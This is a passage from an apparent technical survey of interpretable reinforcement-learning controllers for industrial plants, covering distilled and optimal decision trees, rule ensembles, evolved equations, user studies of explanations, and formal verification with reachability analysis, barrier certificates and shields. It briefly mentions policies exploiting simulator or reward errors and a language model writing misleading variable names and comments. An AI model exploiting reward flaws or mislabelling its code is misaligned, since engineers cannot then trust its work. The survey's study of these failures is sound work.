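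The reward check protects only branches that affected the reward in the test runs. A branch for a rare emergency could be removed without changing the reward, which is a serious drawback in a plant where handling such emergencies may be the main reason for having a careful controller.

### Why the best small tree is hard to find

If a complex policy is hard to copy with a small tree, it may be better to search for the best small tree directly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's but still do not perform as well as possible for their size. A small copy may use its few tests to reproduce decisions that hardly affect the reward.

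The direct search is much harder than filling in a table because all the states that reach the same leaf of a tree share one action, so a change that helps one state may harm another. The best compromise depends on how often the controller visits each state, which depends on the rest of the tree. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, give an example that shows how quickly the possibilities multiply. A tiger chases an antelope on a grid of five by five squares, and the state consists of their four coordinates. Each coordinate can be split at four places, so there are 16 possible tests. The tiger has five possible actions. A tree with three tests on every path has seven tests and eight leaves, which gives

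16⁷ × 5⁸ ≈ 10¹⁴

combinations, although many of them describe the same policy. Four continuous measurements would offer far more thresholds.

Gradient methods, which train networks by following small improvements, don't work on an ordinary tree. If a threshold moves from 2.0 to 2.01 degrees and no recorded angle lies between the two, no action changes and the gradient is zero. If one does, the action for that angle changes abruptly.

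### Trees trained without a network to copy

Silva and colleagues proposed in 2020 to make the tests gradual. In a soft tree, a test such as "is the angle above 2 degrees?" has an answer between 0 and 1:

answer = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − angle))

At 3 degrees the answer is 0.73, so the controller gives the "yes" branch a weight of 73% and the "no" branch 27%. Gradient methods can train such a tree, but a person reading it has to follow every branch at once, and each test usually combines several measurements. The researchers therefore hardened the tree after training, giving each test a single measurement and a yes-or-no answer.

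In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) found that rounding a soft tree's answers to yes or no after training can ruin the controller. Their method, SYMPOL, rounds them during training instead. An answer of 0.73 counts as 1 when the controller acts, while the gradient comes from the smooth curve, so people later read the same tree that was trained. SYMPOL also trains a neural network as a value function, but only to guide the learning.

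The table gives some of their results, with higher scores being better. The node counts are averages over all the tasks they tried.

| Controller | Cart and pole | Swinging pendulum | Lunar lander | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | −191 | 241 | |
| Soft tree | 500 | −310 | −124 | |
| Soft tree after hardening | 128 | −1,343 | −221 | 17 |
| Tree copied from the network | 476 | −854 | −150 | 292 |
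| SYMPOL | 500 | −323 | −57 | 51 |

SYMPOL's trees were the best small ones by a wide margin on the last two tasks, but on lunar landing they still did far worse than the network. Ringer and Tokic's much larger tree scored 233 on that task, so SYMPOL's may have been too small. Training a tree is also less stable than training a network, because changing a test at the top of the tree sends many states down different branches. Marton and colleagues dealt with this partly by collecting more experience between updates as training went on.

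They doubt that their method is ideal for systems governed by physical relationships. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats the view that trees work best with categories, such as whether a square contains a wall. Each test in a tree compares one measurement with one threshold, but the right action in a physical system often depends on a combination of measurements. The boundary between left and right pushes in Anderson's pole balancer was diagonal because a pole that leans right but is swinging back left needs different treatment from one that is still falling. A tree can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. If the boundary spans 24 degrees of angle, steps one degree wide need more than 20 thresholds on the angle alone.

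In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) used their knowledge of the physics to avoid the staircase and make the tree smaller. They gave the tree an extra input, the pole's angle plus a constant times its angular velocity, so that a single test on this sum draws a diagonal boundary.

A tree that people can read may reveal a misgeneralized goal before it causes trouble. Marton and colleagues trained SYMPOL in a grid world where the agent had to pass some lava and reach a goal, both always in the same place. The tree solved the task, but its tests amounted to keeping an empty square on the agent's left and avoiding lava, so the agent followed the wall until it happened to reach the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents with network policies. Reading the tree was enough to reveal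 this problem, whereas researchers had to move the coin to discover a similar failure in CoinRun. After training with random positions, the new tree did look for the goal.

This worked because each test referred to something familiar, such as lava on a particular square. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) instead builds trees for Atari games from 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. In one tree for *Ms. Pac-Man*, the first test is true if "Feature_12" is at most 14,173.283. A reader can follow the tree to an action but can't tell what the test means in the game.

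### Exact search for a tree

Xiong and colleagues' method, SPOT, can find the best tree of a given size for a fixed estimate of each state's value. It alternates between calculating the value of every state under the current tree and searching for the tree with the best actions according to those values. The search treats the measurement, threshold and action at each node as unknowns in one optimization problem, and discards groups of trees when it can calculate that none would beat the best one so far.

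SPOT ran for an hour on each of nine tasks, which had 256 to 7,958 states, and used trees with three tests per path. It beat an earlier exact method, OMDT, on five tasks and trailed it on four. When SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, its results improved greatly on some of the hardest tasks. On one of these, modelled on the FireWire data connection, its score rose to 0.64, while OMDT scored 0.05 after an hour.

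The resulting tree for the tiger covers all 625 states with at most eight rules. Xiong and colleagues describe parts of it as "cornering" the antelope and preventing its escape. These descriptions help a reader, but the tree contains only thresholds on coordinates, and someone else might summarize it differently.

The method needs a complete list of states and the probability of every transition between them, which engineers rarely have for a plant. Dividing four continuous measurements into ten intervals each already gives 10,000 states, more than in any of the nine tasks. Exact search is therefore most useful where a simple, trusted model exists.

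### Rules whose weights add up

A tree uses one path for each decision. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, instead let several rules contribute to each Q-value:

Q(s, a) = sum of the weights of the rules for action a that apply in state s

The controller chooses the action with the highest total. During training, it repeatedly replaces the lowest-weight rule with a better one and recalculates all the weights.

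One task is the mountain car, an underpowered car in a valley that has to rock back and forth to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Each step gives a reward of -1. One learned rule subtracts 28.2 from the value of accelerating right whenever the car is moving left. This makes sense because accelerating right would slow the car before it had climbed far enough up the left-hand slope. The weight is in the same units as the reward, so the penalty is equivalent to about 28 extra steps.

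With ten rules for each of the three actions, the controller scored −147.7 on average, almost the same as a deep Q-network's −147.5. On a task in which a taxi collects and delivers passengers, it scored −21.5, compared with 3.3 for the deep Q-network and 10.6 for a simple table. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower score to the fixed number of rules. But more rules did not always help. On the mountain car, the controller earned a better average reward with ten rules per action than with 5, 20 or 50, although it reached the flag most often with 50.

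People can misread such rules by taking them one at a time. In the version that plays blackjack, one rule subtracts 0.538 from the value of taking no more cards when the dealer shows 9 or higher and the player has 20 or less. Another adds 0.349 to that value when the player has 20 or more. Both rules apply when the player has 20 and the dealer shows 9, so neither alone is enough to tell which action has the higher value. The reader has to add up all the rules that apply for each action.

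### Evolving short equations

Equations can combine measurements smoothly, so they suit many physical systems better. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) presents a method for industrial systems such as wind and gas turbines, where experts are more likely to accept a controller they can understand. The method uses recorded data because exploring on a running turbine would be unsafe.

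The researchers first train neural networks to predict the next state and the reward, and use these networks as a simulator. The method then creates up to 1,000 random equations from the measurements, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication and "if". It runs each equation as a controller in the simulator and calculates the return. It keeps the better equations and swaps parts between them, so that a useful term from one can end up in another. It also makes small random changes to the constants. After 1,000 generations, it reports the best equation at each level of complexity.

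Complexity is a weighted count. Each measurement, constant, addition, subtraction and multiplication counts 1, a division counts 2 and an "if" counts 5. The equation

push = 3 × angle + angular velocity

therefore has a complexity of 5. The networks that Hein and colleagues used for comparison would have had complexities of 1,581 on the mountain car and 2,471 on the cart and pole.

On the mountain car task, the simplest possible equation, acceleration = velocity, was enough to reach the top. More complex equations got there faster. On the cart and pole, equations with a complexity of 13 or more did almost as well as the network in the learned simulator. A complexity of 13 is just enough for a weighted sum of all four measurements, if one of the weights is 1. When the researchers tested the controllers on the true equations of motion, typical equations with a complexity of 11 or more beat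 the network. The network had probably learned to exploit errors in the simulator, which the equations were too simple to do.

Ten separate runs on the cart and pole produced equations that used the same measurements, with nearly the same ratios between the constants. This consistency is useful evidence that the equations depend more on the physics of the cart and pole than on chance differences between runs.

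Hein and colleagues also evolved equations to copy the network's actions, which directly tests Bewley's distinction. On the mountain car, the copies were nearly as good as the equations evolved for reward. On the cart and pole, they were worse at almost every level of complexity and varied far more between runs. The copies had to reproduce the network's complicated outputs, which the equations evolved for reward did not need to match.

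Their third test was an artificial benchmark that imitates the difficulties of industrial control without representing any particular machine. The controller adjusts three settings, called velocity, gain and shift, while an outside demand changes. The reward is

reward = −consumption − 3 × fatigue

where fatigue stands for wear on the equipment. Some effects are random or delayed, and no single set of readings describes the system fully. The simulator therefore uses six readings from each of the last 30 steps, or 180 numbers. A short equation can use only a few of them, so the search has to discover which past readings matter as well as how to combine them. Equations evolved for reward again did better than those evolved to copy a network.

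### Fitting equations to the system and the policy

*SINDy-RL* (2024) fits short equations to the system's behaviour and the reward as well as to the policy. The method starts with a library of possible terms, estimates a coefficient for each, removes the terms with small coefficients and fits the rest again.

Suppose that the true system is next x = x + u, as in Bradtke's small example, and that the library contains 1, x, u, x², xu and u². A first fit to noisy data might be:

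next x = 0.01 + 0.98x + 1.03u − 0.02x² + 0.01xu

If the method drops every coefficient smaller than 0.05, only the terms in x and u remain, and the second fit should come close to x + u.

*SINDy-RL* combines several such fits into a simulator that takes little compute to run, and trains a neural network policy in it. It periodically runs the policy on the real system to collect new data, then refits the equations. After training, it also fits an equation to the policy. An engineer can compare the fitted equations with the known physics.

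The policy equation is still a copy of the network, so the engineer has to decide whether to run the system with the equation or use it to explain the network that runs the system. The result also depends on the library of candidate functions. If a pendulum's motion involves a sine and the library contains only powers, the fit may be accurate for small swings and wrong for large ones.

### Controllers written as programs

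A program can express anything a tree or an equation can, and it can also have memory and named procedures. For example, it could use one set of PID gains while a tank is filling and another once the tank is full. Engineers already read and test such code daily.

Verma and colleagues introduced programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning in 2018. As Xiong and colleagues describe it, people first define a small programming language suited to the task. The method trains a neural network, then searches for a program in that language that imitates the network's decisions. The network guides the search, which would otherwise try an enormous number of useless programs. According to Bastani and colleagues, the resulting programs did worse than neural networks even on the cart and pole task.

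A language model can also write the programs. A researcher describes the task in words, has the model write a controller in an ordinary language such as Python, and tests it in a simulator. The model then revises the program based on its scores. These revisions draw on what the model has learned from existing code, unlike the random exchanges of genetic programming, and nobody has to design a special language first. The choice of program still depends on simulator scores, so the chosen program can exploit errors in the simulator or the reward, just as a network can.

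Wentworth's objection to labels also applies to generated code. A language model may call a variable "stability_margin" and add a convincing comment even if its value doesn't measure stability, so an engineer has to check the calculation.

Distilled trees are easy to turn into programs because each test is an "if" statement. Ringer and Tokic write their trees as Python code and record each branch they remove, along with the reward afterwards. A reviewer can therefore see how each removal affected the reward, which the finished program alone would not show.

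### Why tree controllers can switch rapidly

An ordinary decision tree gives a constant output within each leaf, so its output jumps at the boundary between leaves. Suppose a tree sets a heating valve to 60% if the room is below 20 °C and to 40% otherwise. If a noisy sensor alternates between 19.9 and 20.1 °C, the valve moves by 20 percentage points at every step. A linear controller that changes the valve by 5 points per degree would move it by 1 point.

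Switching can also occur without noise. Suppose the next state is x + u, and a tree with a single test gives u = −1 if x is above zero and u = 1 otherwise. Starting from x = 0.5, the state alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 forever. The best linear policy for the same system, u = −0.588x, brings the state smoothly to zero. An extra leaf with u = 0 for values between −0.5 and 0.5 would stop the switching, but the state would then stay at 0.5 instead of reaching the target of zero.

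Al-Tamari and Kadour observed this effect when they distilled a network that balances a simulated pole with a continuously varying force. The tree had up to seven tests per path and kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs. The network made small, smooth corrections, whereas the tree rapidly switched the direction of the force. The reward counted only the steps for which the pole stayed up, so both controllers scored perfectly. On real machinery, the switching would wear the motor and gears faster.

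Bastani and colleagues' 31-node tree for simplified Pong had a perfect average score over 50 games. An automated search for failures then found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth, miss the ball and lose the game. The original network did not fail in that situation, though the researchers couldn't rule out other failures. They traced the fault to a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action, and overrode that action by adding one test at the top of the tree, a more direct repair than anyone could have made to a network.

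Like a tree, a neural network has to switch between actions if it can only push a cart left or right with a fixed force. The drawback of using a tree is greatest when it replaces a network or linear controller whose output could vary smoothly.

Engineers can reduce the switching by putting a linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed action, as Bastani and colleagues did in a three-node tree for the cart and pole. The output then varies within a leaf, although it may still jump at the boundary. Fuzzy rules smooth the boundary by allowing a condition such as "the room is cold" to be partly true, so that neighbouring rules blend. Hein, Udluft and Runkler learn such rules from recorded data in *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming* (2018). Each command is slightly harder to work out by hand because several rules contribute to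 it.

To limit how often on-off equipment switches, thermostats usually use two thresholds, for example turning the heating on below 19.5 °C and off above 20.5 °C. The controller then has to store whether the heating is on. Designers can also penalize switching in the reward, as Bezold and colleagues did for their on-off compressor. The penalty directly affects a tree trained to maximize reward. A tree trained only to copy a network's actions may still switch more often than the network, so engineers need to count switches as well as compare scores.

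## Measuring whether people can understand a policy

Only experiments can show whether people understand a tree with seven tests better than a network with 67,586 parameters, even though the tree looks easier to understand. Researchers usually give people a policy, or an explanation of one, and ask them to predict what the controller will do next. Many also ask how clear or trustworthy people found it, which is easier to measure, but people can find an explanation clear and still predict badly.

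Saulières describes a widely used classification of interpretability evaluations, proposed by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. An evaluation can test experts on the real task, test lay people on a simplified version, or use a formula instead of people. Most of the evidence about learned controllers seems to come from tests with lay people and from formulas.

### Predicting the next action

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), who trained soft trees and then hardened them, also ran a user study. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, they gave 15 people three policies for the cart and pole: a hardened tree, a list of rules and a simplified network. For each policy, the participants worked out what the controller would do in five states. They finished significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated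 both as easier to interpret and use. The researchers report times and ratings, but not how many answers were right.

To make the task bearable, the researchers had also simplified the network in this comparison by removing its nonlinear functions and reducing each weight to one of two values. A network without nonlinear functions can calculate only weighted sums, so the study in effect compared trees with a crude linear policy. When the participants saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up.

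In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured understanding by counting right answers. They paid 120 online workers to watch a program play a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers drew a diagram of which actions affect which quantities in the game, and learned the equations relating them from the program's training data. Participants could ask, for example, why the program had built supply depots instead of barracks, and were told that more depots would help it destroy more enemy units and buildings.

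Each participant then watched eight new clips and predicted the program's next action after each one.

| Explanation | Average right answers out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 |
| Names of the relevant quantities | 4.5 |
| Causal diagram | 5.5 |
| More detailed causal diagram | 5.1 |

The simpler causal diagram was significantly better than no explanation or a list of quantities, while the detailed one was not. An improvement of about one answer in eight is useful but modest.

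Madumal and colleagues took their explanations from a separate model rather than from the program's own calculations, so they checked how well that model predicted the program's actions. It was right about 95% of the time in StarCraft, but only 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous motor commands it could not handle properly. Its explanations of the walker would probably teach people many false things.

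Reward decomposition, which shows a separate Q-value for each type of reward, had more mixed results. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 124 students who had never taken an AI course. The students watched a program choose which of four objects to attack at 14 points in a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars for the separate Q-values, one saw both and one saw neither. The students predicted each choice before seeing it and any explanation. At the end, they described in writing how the program made its decisions.

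Students who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than students who saw neither. But neither the explanations nor practice consistently improved the predictions. At three of the 14 points, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. Some students tried to weigh everything they had seen when a simple rule, such as attacking the enemy with the least health, would have given the right answer. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

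The bars did help some students find a fault. The program predicted large penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was attacking enemies, although it seemed to attack friendly units only when it had no other choice. All eight students who noticed this had seen the bars. The researchers traced the fault to exploration during training, when the program had sometimes attacked friendly units at random. Its Q-values still included the penalties for these attacks after exploration had stopped. Someone who only watched the game would probably have missed the fault, because the program's choices looked reasonable.

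### Confidence and success

Operators act on what they think they understand, so an explanation that increases their confidence without improving their predictions could do harm. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested whether 100 people could work out from an explanation which goal a program playing Pac-Man was pursuing. Their confidence was only very weakly correlated with their accuracy, and their ratings of how easy the explanations were to use and understand were not correlated with accuracy.

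This task is close to what an engineer would have to do to recognize a misgeneralized goal, such as running to the wall instead of collecting the coin in CoinRun. If operators say they like an explanation, that is therefore very weak evidence that they could detect such a fault.

Greater trust is not always a good result either. Madumal and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with the causal explanations than with the list of relevant quantities, but the explanations had no significant effect on trust. The researchers suggest that the program may have been an untrustworthy player, in which case a good explanation should have lowered trust. A direct test would show people several policies, some of them faulty, and ask which are safe to use. None of the three 2019 studies did this, although it is the task closest to an assessor's job.

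Several recent studies measure understanding and opinion separately. In *CausalXRL* (2026), players of a simple strategy game answered more questions correctly when they had a causal diagram of the program's current decision, and they rated the diagrams highly for trust. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that its explanations of how a team of agents would act improved people's predictions. *ReShap* (2026) has participants work out a program's actions by hand from a readable policy and, in a separate task, say how much they trust programs they watch playing.

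A person may predict a policy's action correctly without having learned anything from the explanation. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) taught people the policies of two simulated robots and tested them in new surroundings. One robot lost reward for crossing mud, which people might guess without being taught, so the researchers showed the mud as plain yellow squares. Experienced plant operators could similarly predict many of a controller's ordinary actions from their knowledge of the plant. They would be most likely to make mistakes where the controller had learned something strange, and a test of only ordinary situations would miss those mistakes.

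These studies appear not to have included plant operators or control engineers. Anderson and colleagues tested students, about half of them in engineering, and Madumal and colleagues tested online workers. The tasks were games, grid worlds and cart-pole balancing. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) says that industrial use requires operators to accept the controller, and that acceptance involves more than explaining individual actions. The user studies provide little evidence about what else acceptance involves.

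### Measuring readability without people

User studies are expensive, and each one covers only a few policies. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, instead measured simulatability by computer. They took trained networks for 16 standard tasks and distilled them into about 40,000 simpler policies of four kinds:

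- linear policies
- decision trees, in which each test uses one measurement
- oblique trees, in which each test uses a weighted sum of measurements
- small neural networks, with two layers of 2 to 16 units

They then rewrote policies as plain Python code that spells out every calculation in order, without loops or matrix operations. For example, a linear policy for the mountain car became three scores:

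left = 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575

coast = −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.63

right = −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054

The controller takes the action with the highest score.

The researchers used the time the code takes to choose one action as a stand-in for the work a person would need to do the same, and the size of the code in bytes as a stand-in for the effort of reading the whole policy. They had to rewrite the policies before measuring them because standard software can carry out thousands of multiplications with a single command. In their original form, policies of the same kind got almost the same results however many parameters they had.

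Trees were easier to simulate than networks when measured by running time, because the computer follows only one path through a tree for each decision. But a network could be easier to read, when measured by size, than a tree with a similar number of parameters. This supports Lipton's point that no kind of model is automatically the most interpretable.

### Whether readable policies have to perform worse

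Kohler and colleagues used the same measurements to test the common belief that a more interpretable policy must earn less reward. For each task, they set a score that counted as solving it and looked for the simplest policies that reached that score.

| Task | State variables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 8 | A small network gave the best trade-off |
| Running "cheetah" | 17 | Some fairly simple policies solved it |
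| Atari Pong | 20 | A tree gave the best trade-off |
| Atari Seaquest | 180 | No simple policy solved it |

On the lunar lander task, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward. Only fairly simple policies solved Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that limiting a policy's complexity can help it generalize. Hein and colleagues' short equations for the cart and pole also generalized better than a neural network.

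The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict from a task's properties how readable its good policies would be. The number of state variables was the strongest predictor, with 81% of the total importance for running time and 36% for size. Part of this follows from the method, because a linear policy or network needs extra multiplications for every extra input, and the model was trained on only 16 tasks. Still, the result gives engineers a reason to leave unnecessary sensors out of a controller's inputs.

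How much performance a readable policy appears to lose depends on the score counted as success. Kohler and colleagues required 3,000 points for the cheetah. Ringer and Tokic's tree easily passes that threshold, although it earned over 40% less reward than the network it came from. Kohler and colleagues also lowered some standard thresholds that they considered too strict. On the simulated robots and the Atari games, even their best copying methods produced policies that scored well below the original networks on average.

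Silva and colleagues' results vary just as much between tasks. On the lunar lander, their soft tree scored 98 and their network 88, but the hardened tree, which people could read, scored −88. In a simulation of drones tracking wildfires, the hardened tree did clearly better than the network, scoring −36 against −87. On the cart and pole, hardening the tree barely lowered its score, although the same method did much worse in Marton and colleagues' later test.

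Some readable policies match or beat networks, so the general belief that they must perform worse is false. But that does not mean an engineer can expect to find one for a particular plant. A readable policy that wins at Seaquest may also exist, although the researchers did not find one, because they tried only certain forms and sizes of policy, all trained to copy a network.

### The maze theorem

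For one class of problems, mathematicians have proved that a readable policy always exists, at least by one definition of readable. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, consider an agent that moves one unit at a time along a grid and has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. The maze has d dimensions and k box-shaped obstacles whose sides are parallel to the grid. They prove that some decision tree gives a shortest route from every starting point, and that its depth, the largest number of tests for any one decision, is at most of the order of

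log k + 2^d

Each test may use a weighted sum of the coordinates.

In two dimensions, the proof works as follows:

1. Extend the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze, and draw a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. These lines divide the maze into rectangles, each either completely blocked or completely free.
2. Inside a free rectangle, the agent can reach any corner without hitting anything. Mansour and colleagues show that it can always leave through a corner without making its route longer.
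3. The problem then reduces to finding the shortest routes between a limited number of corners, which standard methods can solve.
4. The tree first finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines. It then compares the rectangle's four corners and picks the one with the lowest total of steps to the corner and steps from there to the goal.

With 100 obstacles, there are at most 201 lines in each direction. Finding the rectangle takes about 16 tests, eight per direction, and comparing the corners takes three more, so each decision needs about 19 tests. The final comparisons are easy to explain because they are between numbers of steps.

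However, the theorem limits only the depth of the tree. The same 201 lines in each direction can create more than 40,000 rectangles, and the tree may need separate branches for most of them. By Kohler and colleagues' measures, such a tree would be quick to run but very long to read. They also object that Mansour and colleagues call the tree interpretable without checking whether anyone can understand it.

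The number of dimensions matters even more. A rectangle has four corners, but a box in 20 dimensions has 2²⁰, more than a million, and the method may have to compare them all. The theorem therefore guarantees shallow trees only for problems with few dimensions.

The theorem's assumptions also exclude most machinery. The agent moves exactly one unit or not at all, and stops as soon as it stops acting, whereas a cart keeps rolling and a falling pole keeps falling. The result still holds if each move fails with the same fixed probability, but Mansour and colleagues leave other kinds of noise as an open problem. They suggest warehouse robots as an application, and compare limits on drug doses to obstacles. The theorem proves that optimal control and a short explanation of each decision are sometimes compatible, but it doesn't establish whether they are compatible in a compressor room.

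### What running time and size leave out

The three scores for the mountain car are short and quick to calculate, so they do well on both of Kohler and colleagues' measures. Yet most readers could not say what strategy the scores represent without trying several states. Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, a velocity of 0.02 to the right gives scores of −0.53 for left, −0.08 for coasting and 0.60 for right. The same speed to the left gives 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27. The car therefore accelerates in the direction it is already moving, much like the one-line equation that Hein and colleagues evolved, acceleration = velocity.

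Feature names don't affect these measures either. Qian and Zhao's tree for *Ms. Pac-Man* starts with a test on "Feature_12", and replacing that with a meaningful quantity would hardly change the tree's running time or size. Kohler and colleagues support their measures by citing agreement with earlier user studies, but those studies were mostly about classifiers. A better check would be to have people read a sample of the 40,000 policies, then compare their speed and accuracy with the computer's measurements.

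The measures also concern one decision or one reading of the code, but a plant's operators need to predict what the controller will do over hours. A controller that acts every three minutes makes 480 decisions a day. If someone predicts each action correctly 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, they will predict the whole day correctly less than 1% of the time. Many mistakes would be harmless, but each one can also lead to a wrong prediction of the next state. Kohler and colleagues repeated their comparison using the total running time over whole attempts and found the same trade-offs. That total reflects the work of reading the policy many times, but not the harder task of predicting how the plant will respond to each action.

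Of the 238 papers in Saulières's 2026 survey that directly concern explaining reinforcement learning, only 55 tested their method on users, and only 55 compared its explanations with those of another method. The survey's selection of papers ends in 2024. Saulières also finds that the field has no agreed way to compare methods, and calls for more varied measures of quality and for interfaces that people can use.

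Most of the surveyed methods explain either a whole policy (176 works) or a single action (90 works). Only 13 explain a sequence of actions. Saulières attributes this to the influence of research on classifiers, which usually explains either one decision or the whole model.

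## Proving a controller safe without understanding it

An assessor can approve a controller without predicting everything it will do. For a factory's compressors, it may be enough to know that the pressure always stays between two limits. Engineers can sometimes prove this even if nobody understands the policy. They use formal verification, which shows mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range.

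There are good reasons to prefer such a proof to a readable policy, because people often miss dangerous behaviour when they read a policy. Anyone could follow the branches of the 31-node tree for simplified Pong, but it took an automated search to find the situation in which it lost. The linear humanoid policies were plain weighted sums, but engineers still had to run them to see whether the robot walked or hopped. People can also miss failures when they test a controller. One that gets through 1,000 random trials without a failure could still fail up to 0.3% of the time, at 95% confidence.

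The requirement is also often much easier to understand than the policy. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that anyone can state that a car should not hit another road user. Enforcing this rule is hard because an action's consequences may appear only several steps later.

The argument holds only if engineers can obtain proofs for realistic systems, and if they prove the property that matters.

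### Bounding every state the controller can reach

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of starting states at once, where a simulation follows only one. It works as follows:

1. The software takes a set of possible states and calculates bounds on the commands that the network could give in them.
2. It uses the plant's equations to find a set that contains every state those commands could lead to, including the states that the system passes through before the next decision.
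3. It checks whether this set overlaps the unsafe states. If not, it repeats the process from the new set.

The exact set of states the system can reach is usually too hard to calculate, so the software calculates a somewhat larger set that contains it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the exact one. If it does contain unsafe states, the system may be able to reach them, or they may lie only in the part added by the approximation.

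Suppose x is how far a tank's level is above its target, in metres, and more than 1 metre either way is unsafe. The plant's equation is next x = x + u, and the controller is a network with two hidden units:

h₁ = the larger of 0 and x

h₂ = the larger of 0 and −x

u = −0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂

The level starts between 0.8 and 1.0. Then h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.0, h₂ is 0, and u lies between −0.5 and −0.4. Adding the two lowest values gives 0.3, and adding the two highest gives 0.6, so the next level must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. Repeating this gives:

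| Step | True range of x | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.125 | −0.225 to 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.013 to 0.016 | −1.125 to 1.153 |

The controller halves x at every step, but the calculation combines the lowest level with the strongest command, which the network gives only at the highest level. The calculated range therefore widens by a factor of 1.5 at each step, and by step 6 the proof has failed even though the controller is safe.

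Splitting the range of safe levels, −1 to 1, can make the proof work. When the calculation covers the whole range at once, it puts the next level between −1.5 and 1.5, which doesn't prove that the level stays safe. The two halves can instead be treated separately. If x is between 0 and 1, then u is between −0.5 and 0, and the next level is between −0.5 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the next level is between −1 and 0.5. Both results lie inside the safe range, so a level that starts there stays there, however long the controller runs.

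Software can also keep a formula that links the command to the state, here u = −0.5x, instead of two separate ranges. Current tools combine both techniques. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools often had large errors of this kind because they joined existing methods for networks to existing ones for physical systems.

Most tools work forwards in time. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward analysis with backward analysis, which starts from a set of states and finds which earlier states lead to it. Going backwards through a network is hard, partly because many inputs can produce the same command.

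Kresse and colleagues note that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, so no algorithm can settle every case. A tool may therefore return a proof, a violation or "unknown".

### Certificates that replace trajectories

A certificate is a function of the state that lets engineers check one step at a time instead of following whole trajectories. A Lyapunov function, which falls at every step until the system reaches its target, proves stability. A barrier function B proves safety if it meets three conditions:

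- B(x) is zero or less in every starting state.
- B(x) is above zero in every unsafe state.
- Whenever B(x) is zero or less, B(next x) is zero or less too.

For the tank, B(x) = |x| − 1 works, because the value of B at the next step is 0.5|x| − 1, which is negative everywhere in the safe range.

For more complicated systems, engineers can train a neural network to serve as the certificate. They sample states and penalize the network wherever it violates a condition. A verifier then searches the whole region for remaining violations, and the engineers add any it finds to the training data and train again. Nobody has to understand the certificate, because the verifier checks the conditions everywhere. Kresse and colleagues point out the drawback that engineers have to find a suitable certificate as well as check it.

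*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems of both types. The safety certificates cover control tasks with two to six state variables and have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The Lyapunov problem concerns a drone with six state variables that moves in two dimensions. The problem's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, which makes the problem easier for verification tools. A proof about this system applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

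### Blocking actions and handing over to a backup

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and add a shield, which checks each proposed action before it reaches the machine and replaces any that could lead to danger.

It is not enough for the shield to check the next state. Suppose a car is moving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 45 metres ahead, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it keeps its speed for one more second, it will still be 25 metres from the obstacle, but it can no longer avoid a crash. The shield therefore needs the losing set, which contains every state from which the system can't avoid failure. It works as follows:

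1. Before operation, engineers calculate the losing set. They can use a larger set that is easier to describe, as long as every state outside it has an action that keeps the system outside.
2. At each decision, the shield uses the plant model to bound the states that the proposed action could lead to.
3. If these states avoid the set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield substitutes one that does avoid it.

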